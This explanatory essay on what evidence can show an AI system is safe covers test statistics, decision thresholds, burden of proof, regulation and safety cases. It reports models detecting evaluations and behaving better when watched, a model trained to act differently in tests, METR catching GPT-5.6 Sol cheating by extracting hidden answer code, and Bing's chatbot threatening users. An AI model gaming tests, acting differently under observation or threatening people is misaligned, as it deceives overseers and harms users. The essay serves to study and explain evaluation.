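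### When the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and represent real use, and that the system stays the same. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the testers must judge every result correctly. These assumptions are all in doubt for AI models.

Test questions are often variations on one another. If the vendor's engineers generated the 1,000 orders from 20 templates, and the agent handles either all the orders from a template correctly or none of them, the set amounts to 20 trials. The limit on the error rate is then about 14% instead of 0.3%. Failures in use can also happen together, because every hospital that buys version 4 runs the same model. A drug name that causes an error in one hospital will probably cause the same error in all of them.

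Tests can represent real use only if the testers know what that use will be like. A hospital can sample its own past orders, but the developer of a general chatbot has to guess what millions of people will type, and they will type different things once they learn what it can do. Some will try to make it fail. A random sample of orders might not include the one phrase that tricks the agent, but an attacker who discovers it can put it in every order.

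The system rarely stays the same for long, since developers often replace it with a new version. An agent can also change without a model update, for instance when the hospital connects it to a new database or it starts keeping notes about past patients. The board could argue that a small change leaves the error rate about the same, but it would have to support that claim too.

Arithmetic answers are easy to judge, but open-ended ones are hard, and developers often have another AI model grade them. If the grader misses half of the failures, a clean run of *n* trials supports a limit of 6/*n* on the failure rate, not 3/*n*. The grader might also miss one kind of failure every time, in which case no number of clean trials would establish a limit on how often it happens.

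### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a car's brakes, a language model can pick up clues that it is being tested, and it may behave differently as a result. If the hospital agent took care only when it recognised a test, a million trials without a failure would provide almost no evidence about how it treats patients.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a study of training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. In artificial test scenarios, the trained models broke rules far less often. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that someone might be testing them. The researchers found that this awareness itself reduced rule-breaking, so they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

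A year later, in *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They showed each model transcripts from a collection of 413 tests and 333 real conversations and coding sessions, and asked whether each transcript was a test or real use. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real transcript. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big developers in the study scored higher than that developer's older ones.

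These scores measure what models can do when asked, with questions chosen to bring out each model's ability. They do not measure how often a model considers this unprompted, or whether it acts on its suspicion. The scores also depend on which transcripts are used. In one part of the study, all the judges found transcripts written by Claude, Anthropic's model, more like real use than those written by other models. Li and colleagues attributed about 11% of the variation in the scores to which model had written the transcript, and proposed a correction.

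Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that reading what models write can miss test recognition. They looked for signs of it inside six models whose internal numbers are public. In every model, a simple calculation on those numbers separated test questions from ordinary chats, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to a set of honesty tests contained no sign that it suspected a test. Test questions also differ from ordinary chats in subject and style, so the calculation may partly detect those differences.

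A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. This is reassuring about the models they studied, but it covers only cases where the model said it was being tested, and Heidari and colleagues found that models rarely do. Heidari and colleagues also describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

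More trials of the same kind would not help, since the model could recognise those too. Testers need evidence that it behaves the same way when it does not suspect a test. They might get some by disguising tests as ordinary work, or by altering the model's internal activity. Hua and colleagues took the second approach in an experiment that *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also cites. They trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. They knew what behaviour to look for because they had trained the model to show it, an advantage that a developer looking for unknown behaviour would not have.

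### Three results from the same runs

Testers may agree about what a model did but disagree about whether to call it a failure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software setup.

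METR counts a run as cheating when the model improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it treated such runs.

| How METR treats a run with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
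| Counts it as a failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts it as a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although the model did the same things in all three rows. METR does not consider any of the figures robust. Leaving out the cheating removes all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most, and 270 hours is far longer than the tasks can reliably measure. The usual rule depends on METR detecting the cheating. METR also believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

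The best rule for scoring cheating depends on what the result is for. An employer who wants honest work should count cheating as failure. That rule is less suitable for someone who wants to know the most the model could do, because a model that copied an answer might also have been able to work it out. But counting the copied answer as a success credits the model with an ability it may not have.

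METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. In Bayesian terms, the new measurement was too uncertain to change METR's prior much.

### What a safety claim should disclose

Readers could compare METR's three figures because METR published all of them, along with the rule behind each. If a developer published only one figure, without its rule, readers couldn't tell what it meant. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, May 2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, require authors to disclose enough for others to check their safety claims.

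| Type of claim | Example | What others need in order to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | The model refuses 94% of harmful requests in a test set | The requests, the method of judging answers, the scoring rules and the exact model version |
| Effect of training | Training reduced toxic outputs by 80% | The training settings, the model that scored outputs during training, the tests and the original model |
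| Red-team summary (experts tried to get dangerous help from the model) | Outside experts found no help with weapons above a set threshold | The procedure, the threshold and the reason for it, and what the tests covered |
| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of attempts to trick it | The attempts, the written principles used in training, the scoring rules and the model version |
| Overall risk | The model poses a low risk to critical infrastructure | The scope and method of the evaluation, the raters' qualifications and the scoring criteria |

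The requirement would apply when a paper uses its results to argue that a model is safe enough, is below a threshold or has adequate safeguards. It would not cover a score reported without such an argument. Authors would also have to state which version they tested, in what environment and with which other components, and to report the uncertainty of every number. This would supply some of the information missing from the hospital vendor's claim that his agent is safe.

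Some of this material is dangerous to publish, such as questions that test whether a model can help someone make a weapon. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore propose three levels of disclosure. Authors would normally publish everything. If that were too risky, they could show the material to a confidential panel or approved auditors. If that were impossible too, they could report the result as background but not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or fit for release. In an invented example, a developer reports 90 days of use without an increase in incidents, and this counts only as background.

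Repeating a test does not make it a better test. Anyone who reran the vendor's 1,000 orders would get the same perfect score, even if all the orders came from weekday mornings. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that disclosure cannot remove the uncertainty about real use, but reply that it allows others to trace the source of that uncertainty. A reader who could see the orders would notice that none came from a weekend. But publishing them would let developers train later models on the answers, so a published test set may soon stop being useful unless someone keeps part of it secret.

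The proposal would also cover only papers submitted to the conference, while AI companies usually announce their safety results in their own reports. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that companies still want the credibility of peer review for their most important research. That may be true of a new training method, but a company that has already decided to release a model has less reason to wait for reviewers.

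## How strong must the evidence be, and who must supply it?

Even if the vendor published every test order and scoring rule, the hospital's board would still have to decide whether the evidence was strong enough. The board can use decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, to derive a threshold from what it could gain and lose.

### A threshold from gains and losses

Let *B* be the benefit of using the agent if all goes well, *L* the loss if it seriously harms someone, and *p* the probability of that harm, given everything the board knows. If the board rejects the agent, it gains and loses nothing.

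1. Using the agent brings *B* with probability 1 − *p* and costs *L* with probability *p*. Its expected value is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*.
2. The board should use the agent if this is above zero, which means that (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pL*.
3. Solving for *p* gives *p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*).

| Size of the loss | Probability of harm must be below |
|---|---|
| Equal to the benefit | 50% |
| 99 times the benefit | 1% |
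| A million times the benefit | About one in a million |

*Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) applies the same reasoning to a man who wonders whether the ice on a lake will hold him. He thinks there is a 20% chance that it will break. If he would dislike a soaking as much as he would enjoy skating, he should skate, because any chance of a soaking below 50% is low enough. If he would drown, a 20% chance would be far too high.

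The board earlier considered a limit of 1% on the chance of even one death or permanent injury. By this formula, that limit is right if the harm would be 99 times as large as the agent's benefit. A hospital so short of staff that medicines arrive hours late would benefit more from the agent and could reasonably accept a higher risk. Soares's 50% limit on the risk of a billion deaths was only a definition of "safe". As a rule for releasing an AGI, it would make sense only if the benefit were as large as the loss.

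The probability *p* has to include the board's doubts about its own estimate. Suppose the board is 95% sure that the chance of harm is 0.5%, but thinks there is a 5% chance that the engineers missed a serious flaw, in which case the chance of harm is 30%. Then *p* is 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 30%, or about 2%, and about three quarters of that comes from the possible flaw. If the board only needed to be 95% sure that the risk was below 1%, it would accept this agent. Under the formula, it would reject the agent if the loss were 99 times the benefit.

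Jeffrey notes that many statisticians thought people often had no good grounds for putting a number on *p*. One alternative, Abraham Wald's minimax rule, ignores *p* and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If rejecting the agent does no harm, this rule always rejects it, however good the evidence. Jeffrey calls the rule extremely pessimistic because it treats nature as an opponent who wants people to lose. He accepts that such caution is sometimes wise, but says nobody has explained when. Treating the loss as infinite has the same effect, since the threshold falls to zero and no real system can meet it.

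### What courts require

Courts also set standards according to which mistakes they most want to avoid. In most civil cases, the side with the burden of proof must prove its claim on the balance of probabilities, meaning it is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The US Supreme Court's 1979 decision in *Addington v Texas* required something in between, "clear and convincing evidence", before a state could commit someone to a mental institution. The Court explained that a standard of proof divides the risk of error between the two sides and shows how important the decision is.

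As a rough guide, the formula sets the threshold at 50% when wrongly ruling for either side is equally bad, so the court should rule for whichever side is more likely to be right. The eighteenth-century English judge William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. Courts do not officially use this or any other number.

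These standards can sound stricter than they are when people apply them to AI. A vendor who proved with 91% probability that his agent would harm nobody would leave a 9% chance that it would. If the loss is 99 times the benefit, the highest acceptable risk is 1%, so 9% is nine times too high. "Beyond reasonable doubt" means little unless we know what the vendor has to prove. Proving beyond reasonable doubt that the risk is below one in a million is much harder than proving to the same standard that the agent works.

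### Should scientists decide what is enough?

The quantities *B* and *L* depend on what people value, so test results alone cannot determine them. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot leave such judgements to others.

1. Scientists, in their role as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis completely certain.
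3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has decided that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.
5. So scientists, in their role as scientists, make value judgements.

Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Anyone would want stronger evidence about the drug. He also wonders how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists needed to be that the first atomic bomb test would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Philosophers now use Carl Hempel's term "inductive risk" for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

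Jeffrey rejects step 1. He thinks scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to the people who will act on it. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. The probability might be high enough for a vet to vaccinate pet monkeys but too low for a doctor to vaccinate children. A scientist who declares the batch good or bad will mislead one of them. Always using the stricter standard would not help, because the monkeys would go without a vaccine that was good enough for them.

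Jeffrey's point is more pressing for AI models because a hospital can use a model to order morphine while a shop uses the same model to write slogans, and one verdict of "safe" cannot suit both uses.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 98% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 98%, so the value judgement has only moved to accepting that hypothesis. Jeffrey answers that the scientist need not accept that hypothesis either, but he considers this one of the strongest objections to his view. He also admits that his account looks nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks state laws without probabilities.

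*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) gives two further reasons to side with Rudner. People treat what scientists say as authoritative, so scientists share responsibility for the foreseeable harm their errors cause. Scientists also take inductive risks before they have a probability to report, when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results.

Her examples come from studies of whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in laboratory animals. Some animals develop cancer without any dioxin, so the researchers must decide how large a difference between exposed and unexposed animals counts as an effect. If they require a larger difference, they will raise fewer false alarms but miss more real dangers. Only a better study, such as one with more animals, can reduce both kinds of error at once.

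The hospital's testers face the same choice. A good agent gets one order in 1,000 wrong on average and a bad one gets five wrong. The testers run 1,000 orders and must decide how many errors should fail an agent.

| Rule | Good agents that fail | Bad agents that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fail an agent with 2 or more errors | 26% | 4% |
| Fail an agent with 4 or more errors | 2% | 26% |

Testers cannot use statistics to decide which rule to apply. If they report only "pass" or "fail", they have made a choice that belongs to the board. Jeffrey could fairly reply that they should report the number of errors instead, much as METR published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, one under each of three rules about cheating. This works for one or two large choices, but testers also make many small ones, and ten yes-or-no choices can produce 1,024 versions of a result. So Douglas is right about how testing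 works in practice, although Jeffrey's division of labour is still a good aim. Testers can at least say which mistakes they tried hardest to avoid.

The philosopher Isaac Levi offered another defence of science, arguing that deciding what to believe differs from deciding how to act, and that only decisions about action need ethical values. His defence may work for a physicist who studies distant galaxies, but it is weaker for someone who tests a medicine agent, because the hospital ordered the test to decide how to act.

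### Words with a standard built in

Regulators often set a standard for everyone by defining a word. Under *§ 170.3 Definitions* in the US Code of Federal Regulations, a food additive is "safe" if there is "a reasonable certainty in the minds of competent scientists" that it is not harmful in its intended use. The same paragraph says that nobody can establish with complete certainty that a substance is absolutely harmless. It also requires regulators to consider how much of the substance people will probably eat and how it adds to similar substances in their diet.

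This definition combines a claim, that the additive is not harmful, with a standard for accepting it, reasonable certainty among competent scientists. An additive can therefore stop being "safe" without changing, if a new study makes scientists doubt it. Manheim's use of "safe" to mean "known to be safe" was a problem because he didn't say so. The food regulation uses the word similarly but states the meaning, and a regulator can act only on what people know.

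Other regulators have stipulated meanings that outsiders would not guess.

| Field | Term | What it means there |
|---|---|---|
| US medicines | "Substantial evidence" that a drug works | Well-controlled studies from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that it has the claimed effect |
| Large passenger aircraft | An "extremely improbable" failure | No more than about one in a billion flight hours |
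| Electronic safety systems | An "occasional" failure | Between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 a year |
| Electronic safety systems | An "incredible" failure | Less than one in 10 million a year |

"Substantial evidence" means very different things in two areas of US law. For a new drug, it has traditionally meant two successful clinical trials. When a court reviews an agency's findings of fact, it means only enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion. The drug standard also concerns whether the drug works, and the law deals with safety separately. Anyone who wants "substantial evidence" that an AI system is safe needs to say which standard they mean.

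The aircraft figure applies to each kind of failure that could destroy the plane. Test flights alone cannot confirm such a rate, so engineers also rely on their understanding of the design. If a regulator applied the same number to AI without requiring a comparable understanding of the system, nobody could honestly claim to meet it.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that AI companies are setting standards that society should set. They say that the first risk analyses for nuclear systems established limits that society accepted, and that engineers still judge dangerous and military systems against those limits. They accuse AI companies and some AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", which means replacing established methods and terms with vague ones that allow more risk, especially in military uses. Their complaint is partly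 about persuasive definition, since people may still think well of anything called "safe" after the standard for using the word has been lowered. But engineers developed the older standards for systems whose parts they understood. They would still have to work out what evidence could show that a language model meets those standards.

### Should companies have to show that their models are safe?

A threshold for how strong evidence must be doesn't determine who has to collect it. That matters because good evidence is expensive, and people are more willing to pay for it if the decision will go against them without it. Drug companies pay for clinical trials because they cannot sell a new drug until they have the results.

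The AI policy researcher Akash Wasil noticed that some testing of AI models puts the burden of proof on the testers, so a model is assumed to be safe unless they find evidence of danger. He wants AI companies to have to show that their models are safe, and a government body to review their evidence.

- A disaster could permanently destroy humanity or its control over its future, while caution would only delay the benefits by some years or decades.
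- Tests may never be good enough to find every danger, especially if a model has reasons to hide it.
- The companies have more money, expertise and access to their models than outside testers do.

The threshold formula supports Wasil's first reason if the loss is that much larger than the benefit. His second reason is that a clean test proves little when the testers might have missed the danger. If a dangerous model would pass the tests 80% of the time and a harmless one always would, a pass multiplies the odds that the model is harmless by only 1.25. His third and most practical reason is that an outside team with a few weeks of access cannot do the work that a company's own staff could do in a year.

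*Affirmative safety* (2024) develops the idea into a system of regulation. Regulators would list the large-scale risks and set a limit for each, and developers would have to show that they stay below it. The paper suggests example limits of one in 100,000 for loss of control over AI and for a major threat from AI-enabled biological weapons, one in 10,000 for widespread discrimination, and one in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. It cites US nuclear regulation as a precedent, which requires designers to show that damage to a reactor's core is expected less than once in 10,000 years.

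The limits for AI don't specify a period, which is one of the five blanks every safety claim must fill. If they apply to each developer in each year, ten developers that each exactly met the limit of one in 100,000 for ten years would together create a risk of about 0.1%. The paper also sets the same limit for a major cyber threat to national security and for loss of control, which it says could lead to human extinction. Under the threshold formula, that makes sense only if the two losses are equally large compared with the benefits. The paper says its figures are only illustrations, but a regulator would have to defend the figures it chose.

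*Affirmative safety* would let developers use evidence about how a model behaves, how it works internally, how they trained it, and how well the company handles security and emergencies. In one proposed test, developers would receive perhaps 100 models that all behave identically on the chosen inputs. They would have to examine the models' internal workings to identify those that had learned to follow instructions only when they detect signs that someone is watching. But the paper admits that research on models' internal workings had not yet produced anything that would add much to an argument for safety.

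### Objections to putting the burden on companies

One critic said that requiring companies to prove their models safe beyond reasonable doubt would ban AI development, because nobody knew what such a proof would look like. He expected that if officials applied the rule less literally, companies would submit 6,000-page documents that only large firms could afford to write, or would prove something narrow, such as that a model never prints a racial slur.

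He was probably right about what would happen if a law demanded proof for every model. But putting the burden of proof on companies leads to a ban only if the standard is also strict. Under a permissive standard, many existing systems would pass. The hospital's vendor, for example, could show that his agent makes fewer errors than the pharmacists it assists. If nobody can provide good evidence that a particular system has an acceptable risk of killing millions, a ban on that system may be the right result. The critic's narrow proofs are a serious problem, because an official who accepts one accepts a test result without the bridge premise that connects it to harm.

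Another commenter agreed with Wasil but preferred "burden of evidence", because "proof" suggests something conclusive. Wasil's phrase is correct as a legal term, since lawyers use "burden of proof" even when a probability of 51% is enough, but the commenter's wording would prevent confusion with mathematical proof. The commenter expected a typical submission to say that a company had spent a certain amount trying to make the model misbehave and had found no problems. Changing the term would not settle whether such a submission should be enough, since it resembles the clean tests that Wasil thought too weak.

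Strict rules could also stop a careful company and leave a careless one, in a country without such rules, to build the first AGI. The formula's assumption that the board loses nothing by saying no would then be false. If rejecting a system with a 2% risk meant that a rival soon released one with a 10% risk, releasing the safer system could be better, provided that it prevented the rival's release. But every company can consider itself the careful one, so a regulator would need evidence that the company is safer than its rivals and that its release would prevent theirs.

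*Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, agrees that companies should have to prove their claims about their systems. But it calls mandatory certification of all AI systems impractical and warns that requiring a licence before release could protect established companies from new competitors. Limiting the requirement to the most dangerous models would reduce both problems. Few small companies can afford to train such models, though this could change as computing gets cheaper.

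Wasil's model was the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews a company's evidence before it can sell a new drug. A commenter thought aviation would be a better example, because the FDA has sometimes kept safe and effective medicines from patients. Someone else replied that this makes the FDA the more realistic comparison. Too much caution about aircraft mostly makes flights more expensive, but people can die when a regulator approves a bad drug or delays a good one. AI regulators may face the same two risks if AI systems turn out to be good at medicine.

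Where no special law applies, the burden of proof in the United States falls mainly on victims. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that a person harmed by an AI system can sue its developer, but usually has to show that the developer was careless and that this caused the harm. Someone whose bank password was stolen with the help of AI might never learn that AI was involved. Lawsuits also cannot make a company pay the full cost of a disaster if that cost exceeds what the company owns. Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore think that lawsuits can supplement safety regulation but not replace it.

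### Evidence before regulation

Regulators may also bear the burden of proof and have to show that AI is dangerous before they restrict it. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he said that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Several members of Congress from California had objected that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy".

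The dispute is about how much evidence a government needs before it may act. Hardly anyone opposes using evidence at all. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that two US administrations with sharply different views of regulation both told government agencies to base policy on it.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding too much evidence can prevent people from getting it. Companies hold much of the relevant information and may not publish what embarrasses them. For example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, and the company never published a report explaining why. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and many of them have worked for or received money from the companies that regulation would affect.

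Past success can be misleading too. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes are very weak evidence of safety because, by the method behind the rule of three, they cannot rule out a failure rate of 28% per flight at 95% confidence.

Casper and colleagues also compare recent remarks about AI with what opponents of regulation said about tobacco in 1965 and climate change in 1990. In all three debates, people asked for more evidence before the government acted, and their remarks are hard to tell apart. The comparison shows that a demand for evidence can be a delaying tactic, but not that AI is dangerous, because people defending a harmless product would also ask for it. Similarly, Casper and colleagues report that the article by Bommasani and his co-authors did not disclose five authors' ties to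 AI companies. That is a good reason to check the article's argument carefully, but the argument could still be sound.

Casper and colleagues base their own proposal on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI systems, for example by banning a use. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by making them register large models or report accidents. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because process regulation would give governments better evidence. Their 15 suggestions include risk assessments by outsiders, protection for whistleblowers and reports on how people use a model after its release.

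The threshold formula shows why the two types of rule need different amounts of evidence. Let *C* be what a rule costs if the danger doesn't exist, and *D* what it saves, net of its cost, if the danger is real. The rule is worthwhile if the probability of danger is above *C*/(*C* + *D*). If registering models has a *C* of $1 million and a *D* of $999 million, a probability above 0.1% is enough. If a ban has a *C* of $999 million and the same *D*, the probability must be above 50%.

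On this reading, the title of Casper and colleagues' paper overstates their disagreement with Bommasani and his co-authors, whose article set a high standard of evidence only for highly committal policy. The two groups still disagree about how urgently governments should act. Casper and colleagues also say the article's recommendations are too vague for anyone to know when they have been met, and fear that this vagueness could become an excuse for delay.

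An opponent could reply that process rules are more burdensome than they seem, because they take up staff time and may lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers, which is what evidence-based policy is supposed to allow. This answer is convincing for rules that produce useful information, but less so for paperwork that nobody reads, which takes up staff time without informing policymakers.

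### Broad scientific consensus

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do it safely and controllably. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the signatories.

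The statement puts the burden of proof on people who want to build superintelligence, since the ban continues if scientists cannot agree. The strictness of the standard depends on terms the statement leaves undefined. "Scientific" could refer to AI researchers, many of whom work for the companies concerned, or to a wider group that includes experts on accidents and security. "Broad" could mean two thirds of them or nearly all. They would also need to agree on what "safely" means. If half of them took it to mean a risk of extinction below 1% and the other half took it to mean a risk below one in a million, they could all sign the same sentence and still disagree about whether to go ahead.

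Consensus can be good evidence for people who cannot judge the research themselves, and the food additive rule already relies on the opinion of competent scientists. But the scientists' agreement is evidence about the system only if they have examined it and reached their views for good reasons. They might agree because they all trusted the same flawed test.

Consensus may also fail to form even when the evidence is good. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who wrote that people who are determined enough can deny any evidence. Tobacco companies took advantage of this by saying that scientists had to agree before governments could regulate smoking. If scientists must agree before anyone may build superintelligence, determined opponents could keep the ban in place by refusing to agree. Someone who expects a mistake to cause extinction can accept a long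 unnecessary delay, but someone who expects AI to cure major diseases will think the delay does great harm.

The signatories could make the test clearer by naming a panel and a maximum acceptable risk. For instance, the ban might end once 90% of an independent panel put the ten-year risk of a disaster killing a billion people below one in 100,000. People would argue about the numbers, but they would know what evidence could end the ban.

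### What the law requires

SB 53, California's main law on the most powerful AI models, largely regulates process. Governor Newsom signed it a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their assessment of those risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

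The law defines a catastrophic risk partly by numbers, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But it doesn't say how unlikely such an incident must be. A developer has to show what its own standard is and that it follows that standard, not that its model meets a limit set by the state. If the state thinks a developer has broken the law, it has to prove it in court. So the law gives outsiders more evidence without adopting Wasil's proposal that a government body should approve that evidence before a model's release.

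Casper and colleagues found in February 2025 that European Union law fully covered nine of their 15 suggestions, while the United States as a whole had put only one into effect, a government institute for AI safety. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test their models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer that disagrees may argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof on that point.

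The 10²⁵ figure determines which models the duties apply to, not how safe those models must be. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds mainly because governments cannot yet evaluate the models well enough to use a better measure. The Act requires developers to assess and reduce the risks but sets no maximum probability of disaster. An aircraft maker has to argue that each catastrophic failure is rarer than a published rate, whereas an AI developer in Europe must first propose an acceptable level of risk and then argue that its model stays within it.

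## What does a safety case have to show?

After choosing an acceptable level of risk, an AI developer still has to convince other people that its model stays within that level. Engineers in several older industries do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. In a safety case, the developer has to explain why its test results are good enough, as well as present them.

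Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* by Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026). In industries such as energy and transport, assurance had traditionally meant following specific design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* by Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explains that, after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave companies little reason to examine the dangers of their own designs. A boiler maker could use the prescribed thickness of steel and ignore a danger that the rule's writers had never considered. A safety case requires the company to find the dangers itself and argue that it has dealt with them. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise, so the company has the burden of proof.

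### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts from a top claim, such as "Version 4 is acceptably safe on adult wards where a pharmacist checks every order." The hospital's vendor could divide this into two sub-claims:

1. Version 4 orders a dangerous dose at most once in 100,000 orders.
2. The pharmacist catches at least 19 of every 20 dangerous doses that it orders.

The argument gives the reason the sub-claims are enough. If both are true, a dangerous dose reaches a patient at most once in two million orders, which keeps the risk for the trial month below the board's limit of 1%. The evidence supports the sub-claims. For the second, the hospital might plant wrong doses among practice orders in a drill and count how many the pharmacist finds. But the drill supports the sub-claim only if she is as good at spotting the agent's mistakes as the planted ones. The vendor has to argue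 for that too, because the agent's mistakes may look more plausible.

Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for AI safety cases because it leaves out the reasoning that links evidence to claims. The template gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but readers have to guess why that evidence is enough.

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four components.

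| Component | What it contains | For the hospital agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The conditions under which the case holds | Version 4, on adult wards, with a pharmacist who checks every order |
| Objectives | What the system must achieve to be safe enough | Less than a 1% chance of a death or permanent injury in a month |
| Arguments | Why the system meets the objectives | The two sub-claims and the multiplication |
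| Evidence | Support for the arguments | Test results and the pharmacist's drill |

The scope and the objectives together fill in the five blanks that a bare claim of safety leaves open.

### Deciding what is acceptable

A safety case's objectives are stipulated, so they cannot be false. Buhl and colleagues give an example in which a risk is unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in 10 million or more per year. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives an example limit of a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe while the system is in use, where a catastrophe might mean thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Both limits are only illustrations, but if the system is in use for a year, the first is 10,000 times stricter than the second. A developer could meet the second, miss the first by a factor of thousands, and truthfully announce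 that its safety case had succeeded.

A second stipulation enters when developers decide what to argue about. Clymer and colleagues propose six steps:

1. Define the whole system, including the people and software around the AI models, and say where the developer wants to use it.
2. Replace the abstract claim that it "won't cause a catastrophe" with a list of specific unacceptable outcomes. One example is that the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, leave the company's server.
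3. Justify assumptions about the setting, such as that customers will obey the terms of service.
4. Divide the system into smaller subsystems.
5. Argue that each subsystem is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself.
6. Argue that the subsystems are also unlikely to cause one together.

The last step matters because parts that are safe alone can be dangerous in combination. Suppose the hospital uses one agent on the wards and another in the operating theatre, and each orders the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for the same patient. Neither has exceeded its limit, but the patient gets twice the safe amount.

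Step 2 makes the case much easier to check, since people can find out whether weights have left a server. But it also requires a bridge premise, that every likely route to a catastrophe is on the list. Experience with aircraft suggests that safety cases are most likely to fail at this premise. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check that the system met its safety requirements. Investigators traced the accidents to the requirements themselves. In the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, the requirements had not dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor.

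A narrow definition of catastrophe can also make the list too short. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that has learned the wrong goal is a hazard only if it could cause billions of dollars in damage, and who decides. A developer may reasonably limit a safety case to catastrophes, but such a case gives no reason to think that the model won't cause smaller harms.

### Four kinds of argument

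Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments that a developer could use into four types.

- **Inability:** the system could not cause the unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, even without restrictions.
- **Control:** the system might be able to cause it, but the measures around the system prevent it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause it but will not, because it reliably behaves as intended.
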